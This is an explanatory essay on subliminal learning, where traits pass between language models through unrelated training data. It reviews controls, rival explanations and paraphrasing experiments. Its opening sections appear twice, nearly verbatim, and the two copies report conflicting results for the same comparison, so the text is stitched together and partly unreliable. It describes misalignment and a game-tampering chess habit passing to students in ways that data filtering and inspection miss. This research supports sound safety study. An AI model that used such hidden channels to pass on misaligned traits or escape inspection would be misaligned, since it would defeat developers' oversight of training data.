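# Experiments that test whether traits pass between language models through meaning or through shared parameters

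## What are the two channels, and what does each predict?

In subliminal learning, a teacher language model passes a trait to a student model trained on its output, even though that output has no visible connection to the trait. A trait can be any disposition an experimenter can measure. The usual example is how often a model names the owl when asked for its favourite animal. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. It drew attention because developers routinely train models on other models' output, a practice known as distillation, and reading the data would not reveal a trait passed on this way.

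Researchers disagree about how the trait passes from teacher to student. Some think the data carry faint meaning that any capable model could pick up. Others think the data carry traces that work only on a student whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) resemble the teacher's. If the signal is meaning, better inspection might find it, as Hadley and Gultepe (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, but choosing an unrelated student would not help. An unrelated student is probably safe if the signal depends on shared weights, though inspection probably can't find it.

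### The standard experiment

In the owl example, an experimenter starts with a base model, which here means an ordinary chat model before anyone adds a trait. The experimenter uses a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation, to tell the model that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. The model with this prompt is the teacher, and its weights are unchanged.

The teacher then receives requests that have nothing to do with birds. Hadley and Gultepe print a few examples from an owl-prompted Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. One request is for up to ten more values to follow 817, 53, 29, 751 and 372, with no explanation. The reply repeats those five numbers and adds 43, 19, 582, 291 and 857, which have no obvious connection to owls.

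The experimenter then filters the replies. Hadley and Gultepe kept only those that consisted of positive integers below 1,000 with a consistent separator, and collected 30,000 for each animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 in an otherwise much the same procedure. The experimenter trains a fresh copy of the base model, called the student, on the remaining requests and replies, without the owl prompt. The student then answers fifty questions such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word", about a hundred times each, and the experimenter counts how often it answers "owl".

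*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in the founding experiment, students of the owl-loving teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than baseline. Transfer didn't require number lists, since Cloud and colleagues also got it through computer code and worked solutions to maths problems. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), summarising the founding work, says the preference passed when teacher and student came from the same base model but not when they came from different ones, such as a GPT-4.1 teacher and a Qwen student. Most of the later experiments are attempts to explain those two findings together.

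### How a preference could get into a list of numbers

A language model handles text as tokens, chunks that may be a word, part of a word or a number. At each position it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

It then draws one token at random according to these probabilities (called sampling), appends it to the text and repeats the process at the next position.

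The owl prompt must shift the probabilities of the numbers the teacher writes, because otherwise training on its lists rather than the unprompted model's could make no systematic difference. But the shift can be tiny. If the prompt raised one number's probability from 1% to 1.3%, for example, nobody would notice in a list of ten numbers. Over 10,000 such lists, the number would appear about 300 extra times, roughly nine times the usual random variation, and a student trained on all of them could learn the difference.

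The student absorbs the trait through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrow dataset. This training adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in that dataset more probable. Fine-tuning can use hard or soft labels. Hard labels are the tokens the teacher sampled, one per position. Soft labels are the teacher's probabilities for all, or many, of the possible next tokens, so they give the student far more information per position, including information about tokens that never appear in the text.

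Most of the experiments on open models also use LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a small addition:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. The rank $r$ limits how complicated the addition can be, and $\alpha$ sets its scale. Cloud and colleagues used rank 8 on their open models. Whatever the student learns about owls has to fit into $BA$, and Nief and colleagues found that the choice of rank can determine whether a preference appears.

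### Why a rise over the untrained model is not enough

If the student names eagles more often than the base model did, the cause could be the teacher's preference for eagles or the training itself. Fine-tuning on almost anything changes a model's answers to unrelated questions.

Gisler and colleagues measured the disturbance by including a neutral teacher with no system prompt. Their teachers paraphrased plain sentences about things like microscopes instead of writing numbers. Training on the neutral teacher's paraphrases raised the rate of eagle answers from 13.6% to 18.9%, and of elephant answers from 6.0% to 8.8%. The student of the elephant-loving teacher gave elephant answers 11.4% of the time. That is 5.4 points above the untrained model, but more than half of that gain also appeared with the neutral teacher.

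Training on numbers can also make a trait less frequent. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a student inherits a habit of cheating at chess, in a setting where the model can beat a chess engine only by tampering with the game. The untrained model cheated in 10.9% of episodes. Students trained on numbers from an unmodified teacher, or from teachers with an arbitrary modification, cheated in at most 7.3%. Students of a deliberately cheating teacher reached 58.3%, so the effect is clear against either baseline. The choice of baseline could matter much more for a weak effect. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trained Qwen students on numbers from a dog-loving OLMo, which is from a different model family. The students named dogs 5.2% of the time, against 10.1% for untrained Qwen. This is good evidence against strong transfer, but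 because the comparison is with the untrained model, a general drop from training could hide a weak transfer.

Hence the control student, which undergoes the same training on output from a teacher without the trait. The strictest versions change nothing else. When Dubiński and colleagues tested whether skill at counting letters passes through unrelated answers, their control student had the same 11,000 prompts, the same settings and the same random seed, and only the author of the answers differed. The untrained model scored 27.3%, the control 26.6% and the student of the skilled teacher 44.1%. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, define transfer as the increase over such a control:

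$$\text{transfer} = P(\text{trait} \mid \text{student}) - P(\text{trait} \mid \text{control student})$$

For teachers that acquired their trait by fine-tuning on documents, the researchers added a placebo teacher, fine-tuned on documents that mention no animals. Without this placebo, the teacher with the trait would differ from the control's teacher in both the trait and the extra training.

A control of this kind shows that something passed, but not what. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared students of a cat-loving teacher with students of a cat-hating one, both trained on numbers. When asked which animal they love, the first group named a cat in 42% of answers and the second in 39%, against 8% for the original model. So for cats, the students seem to have picked up the concept but mostly not the liking. An experimenter who had only a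 cat-loving teacher and a neutral one would have reported that a preference transferred. The results for owls were different, as students of owl-loving teachers named the owl as their favourite 9% of the time and students of owl-hating teachers never did.

Related traits cause a similar problem. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher one of thirty traits in a category and measured how much its student's probability rose for all thirty answers. A teacher that favours emerald could raise its student's probability of answering "green" more than "emerald". In 678 of 900 combinations of teacher and experimental condition, another answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. A careful test therefore needs students of teachers with other traits as well as a neutral control. Otherwise, it will miss some transfer and attribute some of what it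 detects to the wrong trait.

### Nine lives, or an accident of the weights

Both accounts of the channel start from the shift in the teacher's probabilities, but they differ on what causes it. Hadley and Gultepe explain the difference most clearly. A cat-loving model might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives, or more thirteens because of the link with bad luck. The model learned these associations from human writing, so another model trained on similar text would have learned them too. The meaning-level channel is transfer through such associations in the data, which models with unrelated weights could also learn from.

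Alternatively, the talk of cats changes the model's internal state and, because of a quirk in its weights, this makes a number such as 417 slightly more likely, even though 417 has nothing to do with cats. Hadley and Gultepe suggest that such quirks could come from the random values a network's weights have before training, from rounding error, or from the way networks fit many features into limited space. When a student with the same quirk is trained to produce 417 more often, one easy way for it to do so is to move towards the internal state that the talk of cats produces. Training a student with different weights on the extra 417s doesn't push it towards that state in particular. In this parameter-level channel, traits transfer through patterns that affect a student only because its weights resemble the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues supported this with a mathematical argument that training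 on a teacher's outputs pulls a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher.

Hadley and Gultepe favour the second explanation and tried to test it by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noised copy as both teacher and student. Noise creates accidental connections and obscures learned ones, so it should strengthen a signal carried by shared parameters and weaken one carried by meaning. The change in preferences grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama, a larger open model. This supports their explanation, though not decisively, because fine-tuning may simply alter a noised model more easily. They ran only this one version of the test and accept that noise may not be what drives transfer in the original models.

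After checking the format of the number lists, Blank and colleagues had another model read each list and flag anything that might refer to cats. The instructions gave examples such as 9, the character codes that spell "cat" (99, 97, 116), 18 for the hours a cat sleeps, 4 for paws and 24 for whiskers. When students of the Qwen teacher were trained on the filtered numbers, they still named cats in 67.7% of answers, against 2.0% for the untrained model. I think this rules out the crude version of the meaning account if the meaning has to be recognizable within a single list, but a model reading one list at a time can't detect a slight excess of cat-related numbers spread over thousands of lists.

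## What are the two channels, and what does each predict?

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one language model to another through training data that have no visible connection to the trait. The model that produces the data is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student. A trait can be any disposition an experimenter can measure. A trivial one is the usual example, how often a model names the owl when asked for its favourite animal. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. The effect drew attention because developers routinely train one model on another's output, a practice called distillation, and reading the data would not reveal a trait passed on this way.

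Researchers disagree about how the trait passes from teacher to student. Some think the data carry faint meaning that any capable model could pick up. Others think the data carry traces that work only on a student whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) resemble the teacher's. If the signal is meaning, better inspection might find it, as Hadley and Gultepe (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, but choosing an unrelated student would not help. If the signal depends on shared weights, inspection will probably fail, but an unrelated student is probably safe.

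### The standard experiment

In the owl example, an experimenter starts with a base model, which here means an ordinary chat model before anyone adds a trait. The experimenter uses a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation, to tell the model that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. The model with this prompt is the teacher, and its weights are the same as the base model's.

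The teacher then receives requests that have nothing to do with birds. Hadley and Gultepe print a few examples from an owl-prompted Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. One request is to continue 817, 53, 29, 751 and 372 with up to ten more values and no explanation. The model repeats those five numbers and adds 43, 19, 582, 291 and 857, which have no obvious connection to owls.

The experimenter then filters the replies. Hadley and Gultepe kept only those that consisted of positive integers below 1,000 with a consistent separator, and collected 30,000 for each animal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, follow much the same procedure with 10,000. Next, the experimenter trains a fresh copy of the base model, called the student, on the remaining requests and replies, without the owl prompt. Finally, the student answers fifty questions such as "Name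 your favorite animal using only one word", about a hundred times each, and the experimenter counts how often it names the owl.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in the founding experiment, students of the owl-loving teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than baseline. Number lists weren't required, since Cloud and colleagues also got transfer through computer code and worked solutions to maths problems. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the founding work as finding that the preference passed when teacher and student came from the same base model but not when they came from different ones, for instance from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Many of the later experiments try to explain those two findings together.

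### How a preference could get into a list of numbers

A language model handles text as tokens, chunks that may be a word, part of a word or a number. At each position it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

It then draws one token at random according to these probabilities (this is called sampling), appends it to the text and starts again at the next position.

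The owl prompt must change the probabilities of the numbers the teacher writes, because otherwise training on its lists rather than the unprompted model's could make no systematic difference. But the change can be tiny. Suppose, for illustration, that the prompt raises one number's probability from 1% to 1.3%. Nobody would notice the change in a list of ten numbers. Over 10,000 such lists, though, the number appears roughly 300 extra times, about nine times the usual random variation, and a student that trains on all of them can learn the difference.

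The student model absorbs the teacher's trait through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrow dataset. This adjusts the student's weights to make the tokens in that dataset more probable. Fine-tuning can use hard or soft labels. Hard-label training uses only the token that the teacher sampled at each position. Soft-label training uses the teacher's probabilities for all, or many, of the possible next tokens, which gives the student far more information per position, including about tokens that never appear in the text.

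Most of the experiments on open models also use LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a small addition:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. The rank $r$ limits how complicated the addition can be, and $\alpha$ sets its scale. Cloud and colleagues used rank 8 on their open models. Whatever the student learns about owls has to fit into $BA$, and Nief and colleagues found that the choice of rank can determine whether a preference shows up.

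### Why a rise over the untrained model is not enough

If the student names elephants more often than the base model did, the cause could be the teacher's preference for elephants. It could also be fine-tuning itself, which can change a model's answers to questions unrelated to the training data.

Gisler and colleagues measured the disturbance by including a neutral teacher with no system prompt. Their teachers paraphrased plain sentences about things like microscopes instead of writing numbers. Training on the neutral teacher's paraphrases raised the rate of eagle answers from 13.6% to 18.9%, and of elephant answers from 6.0% to 8.8%. The student of the elephant-loving teacher gave elephant answers 11.4% of the time. That is 5.4 points more than the untrained model, but training on the neutral teacher's paraphrases accounts for more than half of the gain.

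Training on numbers can also make a behavior less common. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a student inherits a habit of cheating at chess, in a setting where the model can beat a chess engine only by tampering with the game. The untrained model tampered in 10.9% of episodes. Students trained on numbers from an unmodified teacher, or from teachers with a random modification, did so in at most 7.3%. Students of a deliberately hacking teacher reached 58.3%, which is far above both baselines, so the choice between them doesn't affect the conclusion.

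The choice of baseline could matter a good deal for a weak effect. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen students on numbers from a dog-loving OLMo, a model from another family. The students named dogs 5.2% of the time, against 10.1% for untrained Qwen. This is good evidence against strong transfer, but a comparison with the untrained model can't exclude a weak transfer hidden by a general fall in how often the students name dogs.

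Hence the control student, which undergoes the same training on output from a teacher without the trait. The strictest versions change nothing else. When Dubiński and colleagues tested whether skill at counting letters passes through unrelated answers, their control student had the same 11,000 prompts, the same settings and the same random seed, and only the author of the answers differed. The untrained model scored 27.3%, the control 26.6% and the student of the skilled teacher 44.1%. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, define transfer as the increase over such a control:

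$$\text{transfer} = P(\text{trait} \mid \text{student}) - P(\text{trait} \mid \text{control student})$$

When teachers had picked up a trait by fine-tuning on documents, the experiments also included a placebo teacher, fine-tuned on documents that mention no animals. Without it, the comparison would be with a teacher that lacked both the trait and the extra training.

A control of this kind shows that something passed, but not what. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared students of a cat-loving teacher with students of a cat-hating one, all trained only on numbers. Asked which animal they love, the first group named a cat in 42% of answers and the second in 39%, against 8% for the original model. So for cats, the concept seems to have passed mostly without the liking, but an experimenter with only a cat-loving teacher and a neutral one would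 have reported the transfer of a preference. The result was different for the colour crimson: students of teachers that love it named it as their favourite 65% of the time, and students of teachers that hate it did so 3% of the time.

Neighbouring traits cause a similar problem. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher one of thirty traits in a category and measured how much its student's probability of giving each of the thirty answers rose. A teacher that favours emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 combinations of teacher and experimental condition, another answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. A careful test therefore needs students of teachers with other traits as well as a neutral control, or it will miss some transfer and mislabel some of what it finds.

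### Nine lives, or an accident of the weights

Both accounts of the channel start from the shift in the teacher's probabilities but differ on what causes it. Hadley and Gultepe put the contrast most clearly. A cat-loving model might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives, or more thirteens because both cats and thirteen are linked with bad luck. The model learned these associations from its training data, and another model trained on similar data would have learned them too, even if its weights were unrelated. Transfer through such associations is the meaning-level channel.

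Alternatively, the instruction about cats changes the model's internal state, and a quirk of its particular weights makes a number such as 417 slightly more likely, even though 417 has nothing to do with cats. Hadley and Gultepe suggest that such quirks could come from the random numbers that fill a network before training, from rounding error, or from the way networks squeeze many features into limited space. If a student has the same quirk, training on extra 417s also pushes it towards the state that cats produce, because that is one easy way to make 417 more likely. In a student with different weights, the same training doesn't push towards any particular state. In this parameter-level channel, traits transfer through patterns that affect a student only because its weights resemble the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues supported this account with a mathematical argument that training on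 a teacher's outputs pulls a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher.

Hadley and Gultepe favour the explanation that traits pass through accidental connections in a model's weights, and they tried to test it. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noised copy as both teacher and student. Noise creates accidental connections and obscures learned ones, so it should strengthen a signal carried by parameters and weaken one carried by meaning. The change in preferences grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama, a larger open model. This supports their explanation but doesn't settle it, because noise may simply make a model easier to change by fine-tuning. Hadley and Gultepe ran only this one version of the test, and they accept that noise may not be what drives transfer in the original models.

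After checking the format of the number lists, Blank and colleagues had another model read each one and flag anything that might refer to cats. The instructions listed the number 9, the character codes that spell "cat" (99, 97, 116), 18 for the hours a cat sleeps, 4 for paws and 24 for whiskers. Qwen students trained on the filtered numbers still named cats in 67.7% of answers, compared with 2.0% for the untrained model. This rules out the crude version of the meaning account, in which individual lists contain recognizable references to cats. A subtler version might still hold, because a judge that reads one list at a time can't detect a slight excess of cat-related numbers spread over thousands of lists.

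A cleaner way to rule out meaning is to pick a trait that has no associations. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to imitate a small neural network filled with random numbers, which turns four integers into four others. No existing text links that function to any word. A student trained on the teacher's word lists and everyday answers, with digits removed, explained 38% of the variance in the network's outputs. The teacher explained 92%, and a straight-line fit to the real data explained 27%. The student's result required soft-label training, and with sampled tokens the figure was zero. Still, it is hard to explain the result through associations between words and numbers, such as cats having nine lives.

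By contrast, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, had a Gemma model answer open-ended prompts with hidden warmth towards a target, such as Catholicism, New York City or Joseph Stalin. They removed everything that mentioned the target, even implicitly, but student models from the Qwen and OLMo families still picked up the preference. Draganov and colleagues concede that the text keeps associations with its target, so the experiment is a fair example of the meaning-level channel. One commenter on the post would call this "subtle generalization" and use "subliminal learning" only for effects that don't transfer between different models.

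Most cases probably involve both channels, because they don't exclude each other. Blank and colleagues describe the teacher's prompt as roughly equivalent to a steering vector, a direction added to the model's internal activations that shifts its behaviour. The same vector can make the model talk about cats, which any reader could learn from, and change the numbers it generates in ways peculiar to that model. Filtering removes the talk of cats but leaves the changes to the numbers.

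The line between structure and accident is less sharp than the example of 417 suggests. Zhao and Zhong found that traits which shift the number probabilities in similar ways also tend to transfer into each other, with a correlation of 0.63 for colours and 0.36 for animals when students trained on sampled numbers. So the data keep some of the relations between concepts, although Hadley and Gultepe argue that a prompt about tigers and a prompt about lions need not produce similar numbers. All of Zhao and Zhong's teachers and students shared a base model, though, and it may be that only models with that base can pick up these relations. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, argues for a third possibility, that models with different starting weights end up with similar geometry in their vocabulary and that a trait can pass through this.

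### Five interventions and what they should do

The two channels should produce different results when an experimenter changes the data or the student. The predictions below assume each channel acts alone.

| Intervention | If the meaning-level channel carries the trait | If the parameter-level channel carries the trait |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated model rewords the teacher's text before the student trains on it | Transfer survives as far as the new wording keeps the associations | Transfer disappears, because the rewriter's choices replace the teacher's |
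| The student comes from another model family | Transfer persists in any student able to learn the association | Transfer disappears |
| The student trains on full probabilities instead of sampled tokens | Transfer grows in related and unrelated students alike | Transfer grows, but only in students with similar weights |
| The experimenter alters the rare tokens on which teachers with different traits would disagree | Transfer holds up if the rest of the text carries the association | Transfer collapses, though the content looks the same |
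| The experimenter varies the distance between the teacher's and student's weights | Little changes so long as the student stays capable | Transfer falls as the distance grows |

Some rows separate the two accounts better than others. Training on full probabilities should help under either account, so it does little to distinguish them until someone repeats the experiment with an unrelated student. Full probabilities also complicate filtering, because removing the word "owl" from the text does not remove the teacher's probability for "owl". Altering rare tokens is also ambiguous. If cat-loving teachers really do write more nines, then the nines are among the places where teachers disagree, and deleting them would delete the meaning too. Varying the distance between weights comes closest to a direct test, but it needs models that differ in their weights and little else, and few such models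 exist.

### Where the inferences can fail

A student that acquires nothing may just be a poor learner. Tang and colleagues saved copies of small models at many points during their original training and used each copy as both teacher and student. The ability to pass on a preference and the ability to acquire one developed separately. One early copy of Pythia-160M, a small research model, passed a larger preference to later copies than to itself, but acquired little from any of them as a student. With soft labels, the finished Pythia-160M passed a preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of those. Someone who had tested only transfer from the larger models to Pythia-160M could easily have blamed the mismatch in weights.

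Experimental settings can also cause a null result. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, and at one LoRA rank the student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers. When the test questions omitted the standard Qwen system prompt, the same student named wolves in only 12.9%, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. A failed transfer is more informative if the same student has learned from another teacher under the same settings.

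Transfer between model families shows that the signal doesn't depend on closely matched weights, but not that a person could read it. Tang and colleagues found transfer in both directions between Pythia and OLMo models through number lists, where it is hard to say what the meaning would be. In a separate test with matching models, they discarded nearly everything in the teacher's lists except how often each number came first in a reply, then drew new numbers at random with those frequencies. Such frequencies carry very little meaning, if any, yet the new numbers preserved between 40% and 92% of the transfer in Pythia and between 5% and 36% in OLMo.

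The teacher does not need to have written the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports on training sets that a model made only by selecting from existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training on the selected pairs made several different student models more sycophantic or more misaligned than training on a random sample did. Whether an effect is shared between models and whether it is readable in the data are separate questions, and an experiment on one is weak evidence about the other.

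Rewording has the opposite weakness, because it can destroy both signals. For example, an owl-loving teacher might use words like "night" and "silent" slightly more often than usual. An unrelated model could learn from that pattern, so it counts as meaning. A rewriter that keeps the sense of each sentence may still replace those words with neutral ones, which removes the pattern. Accidental connections would explain the loss of transfer after paraphrasing, as Hadley and Gultepe suggest, but so would a faint association that the paraphrase removed. Transfer that survives paraphrasing is more informative, provided that the rewriter lacks the trait and is unrelated to the student.

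## Does a trait survive when the text is reworded?

A trait often survives rewording, but researchers use "paraphrasing" for three different experiments, and survival means something different in each. Each training example has a prompt and a reply, and the student model learns to produce the reply. The experiments differ in which part is reworded and which model rewords it.

| What changes | Who rewords it | What this removes | What could still carry the trait |
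|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentences from the experimenter, which become the replies | The teacher with the trait | Most overt meaning, because the teacher no longer decides what to say | Faint associations in its choice of words, and traces of its weights |
| Replies the teacher has already written | An unrelated model without the trait | Most traces of the teacher's weights, because another model now chooses the words | Any associations that the new wording keeps |
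| The prompts | A model or a script | Neither channel, because the replies stay the same | Both |

### When the teacher rewords fixed sentences

Gisler and colleagues ran the strictest experiment in which the biased teacher does the rewording. The teacher and student were both GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote three sets of 1,000 sentences for the teachers to paraphrase. One set avoided animals, one was hostile to dolphins and one was hostile to eagles. A typical hostile sentence calls dolphins vicious bullies that terrorise other sea creatures.

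Each animal-loving teacher had the usual kind of system prompt, but the request told it to paraphrase the text faithfully and stated that its views on the content were irrelevant. The neutral teacher received the same request without the system prompt. Given a sentence about water cutting canyons through rock, the dolphin-loving teacher wrote that "water erodes and shape rock formations over long periods of time", which contains a grammatical error but doesn't mention dolphins.

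GPT-4o-mini scored every paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and Gisler and colleagues discarded any that scored 0.95 or below. For the unrelated sentences, they also discarded paraphrases that contained any word from a list for each animal. The dolphin list included "ocean", "dive" and "sonar", and the eagle list included words as general as "sharp" and "powerful". They couldn't filter the hostile sentences this way because those have to mention the animal. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, then rescored samples from the dolphin and eagle data and rejected between 1.1% and 2.1% of the paraphrases the first judge had accepted. Some had only trivial faults, such as opening with "Sure!".

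Each student trained for ten passes over 10,000 prompt-paraphrase pairs, then answered each of the usual fifty questions 200 times. The table shows the share of answers that named the animal.

| Animal | Source sentences | Student of neutral teacher | Student of animal-loving teacher | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | Unrelated | 34.0% | 53.1% | +19.1 (12.3 to 25.9) |
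| Eagle | Unrelated | 18.9% | 30.1% | +11.1 (5.4 to 16.9) |
| Owl | Unrelated | 13.4% | 16.9% | +3.6 (−1.1 to 8.2) |
| Elephant | Unrelated | 8.8% | 11.4% | +2.6 (1.0 to 4.3) |
| Wolf | Unrelated | 3.4% | 5.5% | +2.1 (0.3 to 4.0) |
| Dolphin | Hostile to dolphins | 34.4% | 52.5% | +18.1 (11.6 to 24.6) |
| Eagle | Hostile to eagles | 13.5% | 26.3% | +12.8 (7.5 to 18.1) |

The dolphin and eagle effects are large, and each appears with two independent sets of sentences. The owl result, however, is compatible with no effect, and the wolf result (p = 0.026) would not be significant after a standard correction for testing five animals. Earlier runs with dogs and flies, which used a different paraphrasing instruction, showed no effect. The intervals include variation between questions but not between training runs, which could matter for an effect of two or three points.

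The 3.6-point gain is much smaller than the 48-point rise in preference for owls in the original experiment with number lists. Gisler and colleagues suggest that their effects might be smaller because the 10,000 examples came from only 1,000 different sentences. A faithful paraphrase may also leave the teacher few choices, so its preference has little chance to affect the text.

### Why this points away from overt meaning

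When a teacher writes freely, its preference can affect what it writes about. Here the experimenter chose the sentences, and both the teacher with the preference and the neutral teacher reworded them. Any difference between the two students must therefore come from the wording, or from small departures from the original that the judge missed.

The results with hostile sentences make it look even less likely that overt meaning carries the preference. If students took their preferences from what the text says about dolphins, 10,000 statements that dolphins are brutal or ugly should have lowered the preference, or at least reduced the gain. The gain was about the same as with unrelated sentences. Frequent mention of the animal can't explain the gain either, because the neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same hostile sentences had no clear effect. Dolphin answers went from 31.8% in the untrained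 model to 34.4%, and eagle answers from 14.0% to 13.5%.

The hostile condition is also a weaker test than it first seems, because the insults didn't reduce the preference even when a neutral teacher reworded them. The teacher's influence therefore had nothing to overcome. The training format probably explains this. The prompt already contained the hostile sentence, and the student trained only on the paraphrase that followed. A model that has just read that dolphins are bullies can predict a paraphrase to the same effect without changing its opinion of dolphins, but it still has to learn which words the teacher prefers. Gisler and colleagues accept that paraphrasing puts little pressure on a model's preferences, and that hostile content might block transfer in a task where the model states opinions.

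Subtle differences in meaning could also carry the trait, though, and Gisler and colleagues say they can't fully exclude such differences between the two teachers' paraphrases. No humans checked the fidelity scores. The judge accepted fewer paraphrases from the animal-loving teacher in all four reported comparisons. For the sentences hostile to dolphins, it accepted 54.3% from the dolphin-loving teacher and 59.1% from the neutral one. So the affection probably distorted some paraphrases enough for the judge to reject them, and milder distortions could have passed.

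A few of the accepted paraphrases softened insults in the original text. One changed dolphins from "brutal predators" to "fierce hunters", and another had them "passionately vying" for mates instead of competing violently. Gisler and colleagues found seven such cases for dolphins, or 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases they checked, and two for eagles. So few softened insults seem unlikely to have produced an 18-point gain, and the unrelated sentences contained no insults to soften.

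Word choice is harder to rule out as an explanation. Gisler and colleagues compared how often each word appeared in paraphrases by an animal-loving teacher and a neutral one. "Wave" appeared five times in the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases and once in the neutral teacher's, but each use suited its sentence, for example in an explanation of sound frequency. Some other words suggest general warmth. The dolphin-loving teacher used "enjoy" eight times and the neutral teacher once. In the eagle comparison, the counts were nine and zero. "Harmony" shows a similar pattern. But among the most lopsided words out of thousands, some will look meaningful by chance, and Gisler and colleagues ran no significance tests for that reason. General warmth also wouldn't explain why one student came to prefer dolphins and the other eagles.

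The experiment makes it unlikely that the trait passes through anything the text states. But it can't distinguish faint associations in the wording from traces of the teacher's weights, because both would survive when the biased teacher rewords the text and the student is the same model as the teacher.

### Other models, and a more serious trait

Blank and colleagues found the effect in another model, Meta's open Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They had a version with a preference for tigers paraphrase answers from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. They removed every sample that contained the target word, then used another model to look for subtler references. A Llama student trained on the remaining paraphrases still acquired the preference.

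The researchers then looked for a steering vector like the one they had found in students trained on numbers. Adding the vector from the paraphrase-trained student to untrained Llama produced the preference, and removing it from the student suppressed the preference. This suggests that students learn from paraphrases in much the same way as from numbers. But it doesn't show whether the preference passed through meaning or through shared parameters, since such a vector can act through both.

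The experiment that Blank and colleagues based theirs on also tested misalignment, here meaning a general tendency to give harmful or unethical answers. The teacher was a version of Llama that other researchers had fine-tuned to be misaligned. It paraphrased Alpaca answers, and an ordinary Llama student trained on 10,000 of the paraphrases. The student gave misaligned answers to 5.50% of test questions, against 0.32% for the untrained model. When the researchers instead chose the 10,000 paraphrases with the most positions where the misaligned teacher and the original model would have picked different words, the student's rate was 7.09%. Each model answered nine questions a hundred times, so the increase from 5.50% to 7.09% is about fourteen answers, which could easily be chance.

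The increase from 0.32% to 5.50% is too large for that, but its cause is less clear than in Gisler and colleagues' experiment. The misaligned teacher often failed to preserve content as instructed. Asked to reword three tips for staying healthy, it recommended high-calorie food, no structured exercise and less sleep. The filter removed that reply, which scored 0 out of 100 for alignment, but it kept everything that scored 78 or more and did not check whether the paraphrases were faithful. The average score after filtering was about 80, so much of the remaining text may have been slightly bad advice that any model could learn from. The experiment also compared the student with the untrained model and had no control student trained on a well-behaved teacher's paraphrases.

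Gisler and colleagues did not test students from another model family, which would have been the most useful next step. If a GPT-4.1 nano teacher that loves dolphins could pass this preference to a Llama student through faithful paraphrases, associations in the wording would be the natural explanation. Nobody appears to have run this test since with comparable filters. Blank and colleagues tested students from other families, but only with number lists.

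The misalignment experiment included a cross-family test with looser filters. A Llama student became somewhat more misaligned after training on paraphrases by a misaligned Qwen teacher, but a Qwen student trained on Llama's paraphrases picked up no misalignment. The researchers called the effects minimal and thought that having to preserve the content restricted the teacher's expression too much. That would fit a signal made of associations, which need some freedom of expression. But the increase in the Llama student could come from bad advice left in the data, and the Qwen result could mean only that Qwen is harder to misalign.

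### When only the prompts change

The third experiment keeps the teacher's replies and rewords only the requests above them. For example, if an owl-loving teacher wrote ten numbers in response to "continue this sequence", the student trains on the same ten numbers after a differently worded request. The numbers keep any meaning they had and any trace of the teacher's weights.

The results are mixed. According to Gisler and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues found less transfer when the student's prompts were paraphrases of the teacher's. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested rewording as a defence in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, but the students still acquired the trait in many configurations.

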